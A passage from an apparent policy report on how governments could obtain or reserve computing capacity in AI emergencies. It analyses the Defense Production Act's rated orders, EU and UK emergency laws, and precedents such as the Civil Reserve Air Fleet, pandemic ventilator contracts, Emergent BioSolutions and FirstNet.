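Under a priority law, a government can obtain compute without the supplier's agreement, whereas a contract lets it recall compute only from companies that signed one. The main American example is Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Under Title I, the government could probably get the 20,000 accelerators in the running example from a cloud provider within a day, at about the market price. The tenant who lost them would probably get no compensation. The Act is much less suited to keeping chips idle. Title I expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

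### How a rated order works

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President require any capable company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and perform it before all others. It also gives the President a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department exercises both powers over most industrial goods and services under the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2025), which defines national defense to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

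A rated order is a contract or purchase order that carries one of two ratings, DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. The government reserves DX for programs of the highest national priority, so an emergency order for compute would probably be rated DO.

A supplier can't refuse a rated order on the grounds that it has promised the capacity to an unrated customer. If it can't meet the delivery date for some other reason, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would delay a rated order it has already accepted. A DO order for compute therefore couldn't displace a defense cloud contract that already had a DO rating.

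The supplier normally has 15 working days, or three weeks, to accept or reject a DO order and 10 working days for a DX order (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Three weeks is longer than the whole recall in the running example. In 2014, Commerce added much shorter deadlines for emergencies (Federal Register, *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations*, 2014). An order can now require an answer within six hours if the emergency has already happened, or within 12 hours if the government is preparing for an imminent one.

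These deadlines suit incident response better than safety evaluation. If evaluators found an alarming ability in an unreleased model, the government could perhaps call it an imminent hazard and demand an answer within 12 hours. The ordinary deadline would apply to orders for extra tests of a model that had shown nothing alarming.

Unless Commerce directs otherwise, suppliers may also reject rated orders on some commercial grounds, including that the buyer won't meet their regular terms of sale or payment, or that they don't provide the item or service (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). A developer that sells access to its models but never rents out accelerators could use the second ground to refuse an order for them.

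The regulations also let a company reject rated orders for a service that it provides only for its own use and has filled no orders for in the past two years. A company that had kept all its accelerators for itself could therefore reject the order. SpaceX couldn't, because it has been renting out GPUs since May 2026. It would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had rented out, which was hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

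A supplier that accepts a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill it. If a cloud provider leases its chips from another company, the rating applies to that company too. The chain clause in the draft contract was meant to do the same. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), suppliers don't have to rate orders worth less than $125,000. A Commerce rating doesn't cover everything a data center needs, because the Energy Department runs a separate priority system for electricity and fuel, and Commerce's rules exclude some communications services.

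### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

A supplier that willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide by the chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology. Spread over 20,000 accelerators, the maximum fine is 50 cents each, whereas damages under the draft contract had to exceed $2,016 per accelerator before a holder would rather comply than pay. The fine alone would therefore not deter suppliers, but executives would take the prospect of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which could make the supplier stop all its other work until it has filled the order.

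A cloud provider has less reason to resist a rated order than a holder has to resist a recall, because the government pays for the chips and the Act protects the provider from damages claims by its other customers. Nobody is liable for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to a manufacturer that had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the protection also covered complying with the government's frequent informal requests to put military work first.

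A supplier that received a rated order could take chips back from a take-or-pay customer and have a strong defense against a breach-of-contract claim.

### An order for 20,000 accelerators

Suppose attackers are using a new AI model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The Department of Homeland Security wants 20,000 accelerators for 14 days so that hospitals can find and repair the flaws first.

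Commerce's rules almost certainly cover rented compute. They apply to all materials, services and facilities that the President hasn't assigned to another department, and they define services to include any effort needed for a national defense program. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority ratings to buy software and IT services. A cloud provider might argue that it sells a communications service, which the rules exclude, but that term describes the network links to a data center better than the computing inside it.

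Next, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program deserves priority. An agency authorized by the Commerce Department can then place rated orders for it. In this case, Homeland Security could both approve the program and place the orders. A hospital or an AI developer could issue a rated order only with government authorization. Even CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, would need one of the three secretaries to approve its program.

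The department should address the order to the cloud provider that operates the cluster, because a developer renting the cluster could reply that it doesn't supply accelerators. The order must contain a rating, an authorized official's signature, a statement that it is a rated order, and a delivery date ("immediately" doesn't count). To get an answer in six hours, the department must also state that the order is for emergency preparedness. It should name the type of chip and the connections it needs, since the rating gives priority only to what the order describes. It may not ask for more than it needs, or for delivery sooner than necessary.

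The provider can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order, but it isn't obvious which order is comparable. The developer in the example pays $3 per H100-hour under a long lease, and at that price the department would pay $20.2 million. A two-week rental is more like one of AWS's Capacity Blocks, which cost $5.97 per H100-hour in October 2026. At that price the department would pay $40.1 million, and the provider would earn about $20 million more than it would have from the developer.

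Under the rules, a provider must put rated orders ahead of unrated ones, but it can decide which unrated customers lose access to chips. It would probably start with idle machines and spot customers. If those weren't enough, it would have to interrupt customers with firm contracts, and a provider that also trains its own models might prefer to interrupt a competitor. The department could limit this by asking the provider to agree on an order of interruption before any emergency.

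A displaced developer that stopped paying rent on the missing chips would have a net loss of $40.3 million if its work was worth $9 an hour, or $343 million if the chips were running frontier inference worth $54 an hour. It couldn't recover this from the provider, and probably not from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had ordered a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the customer nothing. A developer that leases a whole data center may have a stronger claim, since courts treat a lease as property.

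The department could have working chips about seven or eight hours after sending the order if it already had an approved program, a drafted contract and accounts set up. The provider would take up to six hours to accept, and the handover would take another hour or two. Without that preparation, the paperwork would come first, and the rules set no deadline for it.

The government would also save the $4.0 million a year in availability payments under the draft contract. But the developer would then bear the risk without payment, and would have no reason to prepare for an interruption or help with one.

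### Allocation orders and the scarcity findings

An allocation order controls how a supplier distributes its materials, services or facilities. eCFR defines three kinds of action the government can take:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that it hasn't yet received.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it.
- An allotment sets the largest amount that may go to a specific use.

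A set-aside could create a compute reserve by law. If Commerce made a provider hold back 20,000 accelerators for an emergency, they might sit idle for months, at a cost of $526 million a year in rent. An allotment could go further and cap the compute available for training new models.

The regulations allow allocation only when rated orders can't meet defense needs, or when using them would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. The government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that it barely used the power in between. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order from August, calls any request for allocation "extraordinary" and requires senior leaders to be involved.

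Section 101(b) of the Act also requires the President to make two findings before using Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't meet its defense needs any other way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship.

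The statute requires these findings only when an order would control the general market, whichever of the two powers the President uses. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them more broadly, as a condition for every use of Title I, and people often do the same. A rated order for 20,000 accelerators wouldn't require findings, because that is less than 0.2% of the compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, too little to control the general market. An order dividing all American cloud capacity among hospitals, the military and AI developers would require them. The answer is less clear for an allocation order that covers a single large provider.

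A provider might also argue that computing time is a service, not a "material," but that would help the government by removing the need for findings. The executive branch hasn't always read "material" to exclude services. In March 2020, when President Trump made the findings for protective equipment and ventilators, his order treated control of materials in the civilian market as including "applicable services."

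### Does the Act reach how compute is used?

Rated orders secure compute for the government. Rozenshtein compares them to jumping a queue, because the government gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. This is the least controversial use of Title I, but it gives the government no say over how other customers use the compute they keep.

A rated order can therefore stop a training run only as a side effect, when the government needs the same chips for something else. If an agency feared a particular run and ordered all 100,000 accelerators just to leave them switched off, it would be ordering capacity it had no use for, which the regulations forbid. The developer could also move the run to another data center.

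According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act more broadly, holding that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have stated such a power clearly. The regulations partly support his view, since they let companies refuse to provide a service they don't perform. But the statute lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary, which could include conditions on their use.

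Lawyers debated these readings in February 2026, after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. One question was whether the government could demand Anthropic's model, Claude, without the company's usage restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, but that an order to retrain the model would be harder to defend because a retrained model looks more like a new product.

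By the same distinction, the government has a stronger legal case when it orders standard machines on standard terms, which cloud companies sell every day. A provider may never have sold machines in a sealed room with cleared staff and no outside network connection. Requiring a developer's engineers to run a dangerous model for the government goes further still. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when agencies claim vast powers from unclear laws, so an agency that expects to need any of these services should buy a small amount beforehand, so that the provider could hardly claim not to offer them.

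To cap the compute that developers may use for training, the government would have to rely almost entirely on the broad reading of the allocation power. A cap seems to fit the definition of an allotment, but the government would have to show that limiting AI training promotes the national defense, which it has never tried to do.

### Is Title I in force?

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law set the current expiry date of December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It became law on September 2 (GovCon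 Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

Title I was therefore in force in early December 2026, with only days left. If it lapses again, the protection from lawsuits and the section on voluntary agreements between companies will remain, because both are permanent. The government will also keep a separate priority power for military orders under the Selective Service Act, which Commerce's rules also draw on. That power would be little help to a civilian agency that needed accelerators for hospitals. An agency planning to recall compute under Title I would need a contract as a backup, or a law that didn't expire every few months.

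The Energy Department's August 2026 order puts one office, which handles cybersecurity and emergency response, in charge of approving most of the department's priority ratings. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, can still issue ratings for its own programs. The order could matter for compute because data centers need electricity and the department can also ask for priority on industrial goods and services for its energy programs.

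A bill called the DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. It would also limit the President's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

The bill would bring Title I closer to having a trigger, because the President would usually have to declare a national emergency before an agency could place a rated order. At present, an agency can place one for an approved program without any declared emergency, so it could use one to obtain compute for testing a suspicious model. Having to declare an emergency first might alarm the public and delay the tests. The requirement would make the power harder to abuse, but it would still protect compute holders only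 weakly, because the President would both call for the compute and decide whether there is an emergency.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Two European Union laws grant similar-sounding powers, but neither was written for taking back compute that somebody is using. British ministers have a broader power, which they would have to turn into detailed rules during the emergency.

| Law | Who activates it | Can a supplier refuse? | Would it reach rented accelerators? |
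|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act (2023) | EU governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | Not if it accepted this duty in return for public support or special status | No, it covers the production of chips |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | EU governments, on a proposal from the Commission | Yes, but it is bound once it accepts | Probably not, since it covers goods and excludes semiconductors |
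| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Only if the regulations allow it | Probably, if the chips are in the UK |

Under the EU Chips Act, the Commission can place priority-rated orders with certain chip manufacturers during a serious shortage. The manufacturer gets a fair price and protection from claims by customers whose orders it has to delay, much as in the United States. But new chips take months to make, so such an order would not help in a two-week emergency. The EU was preparing a revision of the act in 2026. To be useful for a recall, the revised act would have to cover cloud services as well as factories.

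The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act began to apply in May 2026. The Commission first proposed compulsory priority orders, but the final law has priority requests, which a company may decline. A cloud company that expected to lose money on a request would have little reason to accept it.

The British law covers existing hardware because emergency regulations can allow the government to requisition property, with or without compensation. Ministers must believe that the regulations are urgently needed and proportionate to a threat of serious damage, such as a failure of health services or energy supplies. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, so a 14-day recall would need its approval within the first week. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

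British ministers didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so cloud companies and officials have no precedent to follow. The government would have to write rules on notice, handover and payment while dealing with the emergency. It also couldn't use the law to take accelerators in other countries, and frontier developers run many of theirs in the United States.

### Priority schemes for telecommunications

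American telephone carriers already give some users priority in an emergency without waiting for a new government order. Under the Telecommunications Service Priority program, organizations such as hospitals and emergency services register their important lines in advance, and the government assigns each line a priority level from 1 to 5. When a storm damages the network, the carrier must repair registered lines before others, starting with those of the highest priority.

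Wireless Priority Service lets an approved user dial a short code to move an individual call to the front of the queue for the next free channel. Carriers generally couldn't cut off other calls to make room until 2022, when the Federal Communications Commission changed its rules to let them do so for the highest-ranking users. They still may not interrupt calls to 911. FirstNet, a network for police, firefighters and ambulance crews that AT&T runs under a federal contract, can also move other users off its reserved frequencies.

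Cloud companies could rank users of AI models in the same way. A hospital or power company would register before an emergency, and the provider would answer its requests first when the system was overloaded. The provider wouldn't have to clear any machines or admit a new user, so it could start prioritizing these requests almost immediately. It could also interrupt only as much ordinary work as necessary to serve the registered users, and protect some services from interruption, as carriers protect 911 calls.

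The main difficulty would be deciding who may register. If every company could claim that its work was critical, priority would mean little, so someone outside the provider would have to check the claims and remove users who no longer qualified. The scheme would also work only for inference, which consists of small, separate requests that the provider can move up a queue one at a time. If evaluators needed to retrain a dangerous model, the provider would still have to take accelerators from other users.

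## What have defense and medical reserve contracts achieved?

Governments have also arranged in advance to use private aircraft, factories and phone networks in an emergency. These reserves have worked best when the company already did the same work every day. American airlines carry troops and cargo for the military in peacetime, and in August 2021 several began flying evacuees from Afghanistan one day after the Pentagon called on them. By contrast, the US government paid a vaccine maker about $27 million a month to keep capacity ready, although its Baltimore plant had never run at full capacity. About three-quarters of the doses the plant made went to waste.

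### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of aircraft that American airlines have promised to the military for emergencies. It dates from the early 1950s, and in September 2024 it had about 441 aircraft from 27 airlines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The airlines use these aircraft for their own customers until the military needs them.

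Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* describes three stages of activation. Stage I is for small regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major regional war and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can order any of them with the defense secretary's approval. Depending on the stage, airlines then have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get aircraft ready, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The military asks for volunteers first and activates the fleet only if they can't provide enough aircraft.

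The airlines supply crews as well as aircraft, so the military doesn't have to find crews itself. The airlines continue to operate and maintain the aircraft during an activation, and they can turn down a mission because of its operational risk.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet's first activation, for the Gulf War, lasted from August 1990 to May 1991, according to We Are The Mighty's *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The fleet provided 62% of the Air Force's passenger airlift capability and 27% of its cargo capability, according to *Military Airlift* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The second activation, for the invasion of Iraq, ended in June 2003.

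The third activation came on August 22, 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, and they began flying the next day, according to Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*. Military aircraft flew people out of Kabul, and the airlines carried them onward from safer places.

This is a good record, with some limits. The Gulf War figures give the airlines' share of the total airlift, which doesn't show how many of the promised aircraft arrived on time. In 2021, the Pentagon took only 4% of the fleet, which had 450 aircraft at the time, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated*. By contrast, the recall in the running example would take a fifth of a developer's cluster.

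### Paying airlines with regular business

GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) explains that airlines commit aircraft to the fleet in exchange for peacetime business. Members carry more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo on an ordinary day. The government may pay somewhat more for these flights than it would if any airline could bid, but it gets transport for its money even if no emergency occurs.

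The military also learns from regular business which airlines can do the work. An airline must have provided comparable commercial service for a year before it can bid for a contract. Military inspectors examine its aircraft, crews and maintenance, and they review its safety record and finances every six months. The military knows much more about these airlines than Southern California Edison knew about its interruptible customers.

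The prospect of future business also gives an airline a reason to answer a call that loses money. Suppose an airline makes $10 million a year from military flights, and answering a call would cost it $15 million. If refusing meant losing its place in the program, it would give up $10 million every year from then on, so it should answer. The military could impose this cost by giving the flights to another airline, without asking a court for damages. But an airline that expected to lose $200 million from a call might refuse and accept the loss of its military business.

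The arrangement also weakens when the military has too little business to share, or shares it unevenly. In 2002, GAO found that Boeing 747s had flown 94% of 946 recent peacetime missions by commercial aircraft. Some members had no 747s, so they couldn't bid for cargo flights. GAO reported in 2013 that from 2002 to 2010 the military flew its own aircraft more than crew training required, and that it didn't know whether it had used commercial airlines as much as practicable. In 2009, GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't assessed the risks from changes in the supply of charter passenger aircraft.

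The fleet has so far survived these problems. It had 24 member airlines in August 2021 and 27 three years later.

### Rated orders in the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government relied mainly on rated orders. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) lists nine rated contracts for 180,906 ventilators. The contracts were worth $2.34 billion, or about $12,900 for each ventilator and its accessories. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded seven of the nine by April 14, about a month after the President declared a national emergency.

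The ventilators took much longer to arrive. Philips had until the end of May to deliver its first 2,500 and until December to deliver 43,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Officials told GAO that companies had delivered most of the 180,906 by the end of September. By then, HHS had reduced two of the orders because demand had fallen. GAO wrote "nearly all" in its report's summary but only "the majority" in the body, and HHS didn't provide detailed delivery figures.

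Part of the delay was unavoidable because factories had to make the ventilators. Nearly 80,000 were to come from partnerships with Ford and General Motors, which had spare capacity but didn't normally make medical equipment. A caller seeking existing accelerators wouldn't have to wait for them to be made.

The Pentagon's supply agency avoided another part of the delay by ordering ventilators through contracts it already had. It began ordering 8,000 of them on March 26, before any customer had asked. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that using existing contracts saved the time needed to write new ones. One customer had early delays after changing its order, and the other 15 reported no significant delays.

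HHS was less prepared. Only three of its 20 contracting officers had used priority ratings before, and it had no formal training in them. Participants in a pandemic exercise it led in 2019 were unsure how the Defense Production Act applied to medical shortages. HHS recommended clarifying this but hadn't done so when COVID-19 arrived. Other parts of the government use ratings routinely. The agencies examined in GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) placed more than 2.5 million of them between 2018 and 2024, and the Pentagon uses them to buy aircraft and ships.

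Ratings also became less useful as more companies had them. Ventilators and N95 masks both require meltblown fabric, and more than 10 companies with rated contracts were trying to buy it at the same time. Priority couldn't help all of them, so officials worked with the companies to find other suppliers and ways of making the fabric. If several agencies placed rated orders for the same type of accelerator, someone would similarly have to choose among them.

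The mask shortage eased as factories made more masks. American companies increased N95 production from about 46 million masks in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The government paid for part of the expansion. But in September 2020, six months into the emergency, state and local governments were still waiting for more than 2.7 million medical-grade N95s.

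By September 2021, agencies had placed 73 ratings for medical goods, including 20 for vaccine supplies such as syringes and vials, and six on contracts to manufacture vaccines. Manufacturers told GAO that the ratings kept their supplies arriving steadily. GAO heard from only a few companies, all of which had benefited from the priority, so their answers are little evidence of the effect on anyone else. One vaccine maker did warn, however, that ratings could reduce supplies for other lifesaving medicines, such as the flu vaccine.

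### Harm to other customers

The clearest case of such harm involved Tepezza, then the only drug approved in the United States for thyroid eye disease. Its maker, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on a contractor, Catalent, to prepare the finished drug. In December 2020, Horizon announced that the government had ordered Catalent to prioritize COVID-19 vaccines, and that this had led to the cancellation of Tepezza production slots Horizon had under contract.

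About 2,000 patients may have gone without the eye disease drug Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One woman had received six of her eight doses when supplies ran out. By the end of March 2021 her vision was blurring again, and she had stopped driving on freeways. Horizon Therapeutics reported that its Tepezza sales roughly doubled in 2021 to $1.66 billion, although the shortage had lasted into April.

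A few hours at Catalent's plant might have prevented the Tepezza shortage. *Applying the Defense Production Act to Pharmaceuticals* (Smith, 2021) cites an investor's report that this would have been enough to meet demand. The report is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the drug has few users. HHS later wrote a template to help its staff assess how a rating would affect a supplier's other contracts.

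The same thing could happen to a small cloud customer, such as a hospital that runs an important service on 50 accelerators and loses them in a recall of 20,000. The caller would hardly miss those 50, so it would make sense to let the provider exempt small critical users that had registered before the emergency.

Some vaccine makers complained that the Act had also disrupted supplies outside the United States, according to FreightWaves, and the government eventually removed the ratings for vaccines from Sanofi, AstraZeneca and Novavax.

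### Emergent BioSolutions

HHS's contract with Emergent BioSolutions shows the risk of paying for capacity without checking that it works. HHS signed the contract in May 2020 to reserve and expand vaccine production at the company's Maryland sites. It was eventually worth $651 million, including $542 million to reserve capacity, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

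HHS owed Emergent a fee of about $27 million a month even if the company made nothing, and HHS couldn't carry unused capacity over to a later month. If the government ordered vaccines, the fee counted toward the cost of making them. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that reserving the capacity cost the company very little, so a large part of the fee was profit.

The contract required Emergent to keep its plants ready to make vaccines to federal quality standards. But the Baltimore plant had mostly done research and development for eight years, and on April 1, 2020, HHS's biomedical research agency found "substantial evidence" that it didn't meet those standards. In June, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Emergent that it didn't consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent began making commercial batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before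 it had fixed all the problems.

The plant then had to make AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines at the same time. Emergent later told the FDA that this sudden expansion had strained its equipment as the plant "operated at full capacity for the first time." AstraZeneca sent staff to help in late 2020, and they concluded that poor cleaning was partly responsible for repeated contamination. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its vaccine might be contaminated, and production stopped from April to July.

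The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) that nearly 400 million doses had been wasted by May 2022. It raised the total to 525 million that August. The FDA had released a little over 180 million doses. Democratic staff wrote these reports about a contract from the first Trump administration, so they had a political reason to be harsh, but the reports quote Emergent's emails and FDA inspections at length.

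Emergent also made the problems harder to find. Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked vaccine batches as having possible quality problems. An outside consultant wrote that they did this "to avoid drawing attention."

HHS ended the contract in November 2021 after paying $330 million, leaving about $320 million unpaid. HHS could have ended it for default but chose to end it by agreement to avoid a long legal battle. It didn't ask for a refund of earlier payments because the FDA had released some of the vaccine.

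HHS enforced the contract less strictly than it was written. It could have refused to pay the monthly reservation fee until the plant passed an inspection or made several good batches in a row at full scale. A buyer in a pandemic might reasonably accept some risk to get vaccines sooner, but HHS could have paid for repairs and test batches first and started paying the reservation fee later.

The draft compute contract could have a similar problem, because its small yearly test might not reveal that the network or storage couldn't handle a full recall. Under the earlier assumptions, one full-scale test before the first availability payment would cost the holder about $480,000. That seems worthwhile, since the contract pays the holder $4 million a year.

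### EU FAB

The European Union has a newer version of the same idea, called EU FAB, which is meant to give it priority access to vaccines in the next emergency. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) found that none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements for vaccines during the pandemic gave it priority access, whereas British and American agreements did.

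In June 2023, the EU signed contracts to reserve capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). The reserved plants are in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, and together they can make three types of vaccine. Their owners must keep the equipment up to date, train staff and monitor supplies. In a public health emergency, the European Commission can buy vaccines and activate the network.

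The budget is €160 million a year for up to eight years, according to European Commission slides (2022). That comes to €1.28 billion over the full eight years, or about €0.49 a year for each dose of yearly capacity. The companies keep ownership of the plants, and the vaccines cost extra.

EU FAB has little track record. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* (2025) notes that the EU had never activated its wider emergency framework for medical supplies. The choice of companies is reassuring, since Pfizer, one of the contractors, had already mass-produced a COVID-19 vaccine. But the purchase contracts will set the delivery deadlines, so officials may still be negotiating those deadlines after an emergency has begun.

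The Commission planned a smaller pilot in 2026 for gloves and masks, with a budget of €34 million over three years. According to the Commission's *HERA to launch three new funding actions to strengthen EU health preparedness*, suppliers would hold finished stock that the EU could buy before other customers. After a purchase, they would either replace the stock or reserve an equal amount of production capacity. The stock would cover the first days of an emergency, while a reserved factory was still starting production.

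### FirstNet

FirstNet is AT&T's network for emergency workers, and AT&T can sell any capacity they aren't using to ordinary customers. In 2017 a federal authority gave AT&T a 25-year contract to build and run the network. AT&T received $6.5 billion and the use of radio frequencies, and agreed to pay the authority about $18 billion over the contract.

AT&T therefore earns money from the reserved frequencies every day and has a commercial reason to maintain the network, because its ordinary customers use it too. When emergency workers need the capacity, the network gives them priority automatically, so nobody has to issue an order or wait for a notice period.

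However, a failure at AT&T can affect both groups. In December 2020, a bomb outside an AT&T building in Nashville cut off service across the region, including for some FirstNet users. In February 2024, a configuration error took down AT&T's mobile network and FirstNet nationwide. The Federal Communications Commission found that full recovery took at least 12 hours, though AT&T restored FirstNet before its ordinary service. The Commerce Department's inspector general has criticized the federal authority's oversight of AT&T's work.

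Priority on a shared system therefore protects well against congestion but poorly against a failure of the system itself. A hospital with priority access to one company's AI models would need a second provider in case the first went down.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Arrangement | Notice | Cost of readiness | Emergency use | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | 24 to 72 hours | Peacetime flights reserved for members | Three activations by 2021 | 62% of passenger and 27% of cargo airlift capability in the Gulf War |
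| Rated ventilator orders | None agreed beforehand | No standing fee | Nine contracts in 2020 | Most of about 181,000 within six months |
| Emergent BioSolutions | About two months from contract to first commercial batches | About $27 million a month | In use from July 2020 | A little over 180 million doses released, 525 million wasted |
| EU FAB | Set in each purchase contract | €160 million a year | No reported activation | Untested |
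| FirstNet | Automatic | $6.5 billion and use of radio frequencies | Continuous | Priority in daily use, with major outages in 2020 and 2024 |

A contractor's recent practice seems to matter more than the size of its fee. Airlines and AT&T did much the same work in an emergency as they normally did, while Emergent had to expand suddenly and Ford and General Motors had to learn to make ventilators. Cloud providers are closer to the airlines because they already move customers on and off accelerators, but they have less practice running sealed facilities for dangerous models. Buying a small amount of that service before an emergency would train their staff and strengthen the legal case for a later rated order.

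The buyer needs practice too. The Pentagon's supply agency ordered ventilators quickly through contracts it already used, and the military knows its airlines well because it regularly buys flights from them and inspects their aircraft. HHS, by contrast, had to learn how to use its priority powers during the pandemic. An agency that expects to need 20,000 accelerators in an emergency could prepare by renting a few hundred every year from the providers it would use then, with the same accounts and security checks.

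Even the air fleet's three activations never reached Stage III, in which the military could call on every aircraft the airlines had promised. The record therefore supports calling on part of an industry's capacity for a limited time, but gives much less reason to expect that companies would hand over most of their capacity.

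## How would a standing computing reserve work?

A standing computing reserve is a group of machines whose owners have agreed in advance to lend part of their capacity in an emergency, with the accounts, rules and staff already in place. The United States improvised something similar in March 2020, when government laboratories, universities and technology companies took about a week to start lending supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers. Federal officials drew up a blueprint for a permanent version in 2021, but five years later they had apparently produced only a pilot office, an exercise and a workshop. Research supercomputers could help with some incidents involving frontier AI models, mainly when investigators need a closed machine for days or weeks, but they would be a poor way to give thousands of hospitals access to a model at once.

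### The COVID-19 consortium

On March 17, 2020, Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, proposed to the White House that the owners of powerful computers pool them for research on the coronavirus. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium opened its website six days later. Its founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research.

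The members of the COVID-19 computing consortium signed no contracts with one another. *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an account by its organizers, reports that they agreed only to a short statement of intent. They would lend machines and expertise for free, take part at their own risk, and not try to influence or restrict one another.

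Within several months the consortium had 43 members. Their machines contained over 50,000 GPUs and could perform more than 600 quadrillion calculations a second (600 petaflops). If all of those GPUs had been V100s, Nvidia's leading data center chip when the pandemic began, they could have done about as much AI arithmetic as 6,300 H100s, or roughly a third of the 20,000 accelerators in the running example.

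The organizers could move quickly because NSF already had an online system that handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year, and they adapted it in about three days. Scientific reviewers judged each proposal on its likely benefit, its feasibility, the team's experience and whether it needed a supercomputer. A second committee, of people from the organizations lending the machines, then matched approved projects to suitable systems. Researchers could ask for a machine they already knew. Once matched, they got an account through the host's usual approval process.

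An Energy Department official told the data center magazine DCD that reviews took about three days instead of the usual three months. The hosts' approvals typically took a day or two, faster than the organizers had expected. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

### What the projects produced and displaced

By the end of 2021 the consortium had supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other results. A team in Tennessee used supercomputers to predict which existing drugs might work against the virus. Laboratory tests then identified three approved drugs that made the live virus less infectious. Researchers at Duke University simulated the airflow in a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and used the results to apply for emergency authorization from the FDA.

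The organizers nevertheless called the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed." Patient-care projects could have helped soonest but were less successful than the basic research. The patient-care teams had less experience with supercomputers and couldn't freely use patient data, and the consortium had few links to the people treating patients. This assessment is fairly convincing because the organizers had good reason to present their work favorably. A recall of accelerators for hospitals could disappoint in the same way if nobody had arranged beforehand for the hospitals to use them.

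Lending the machines also delayed other research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the blueprint for a permanent reserve, acknowledges this but doesn't give the number of delayed projects or the length of the delays. The consortium work also tired many of the researchers DCD interviewed. None of the interviewees were paid for it, and many did it on top of their other laboratory duties.

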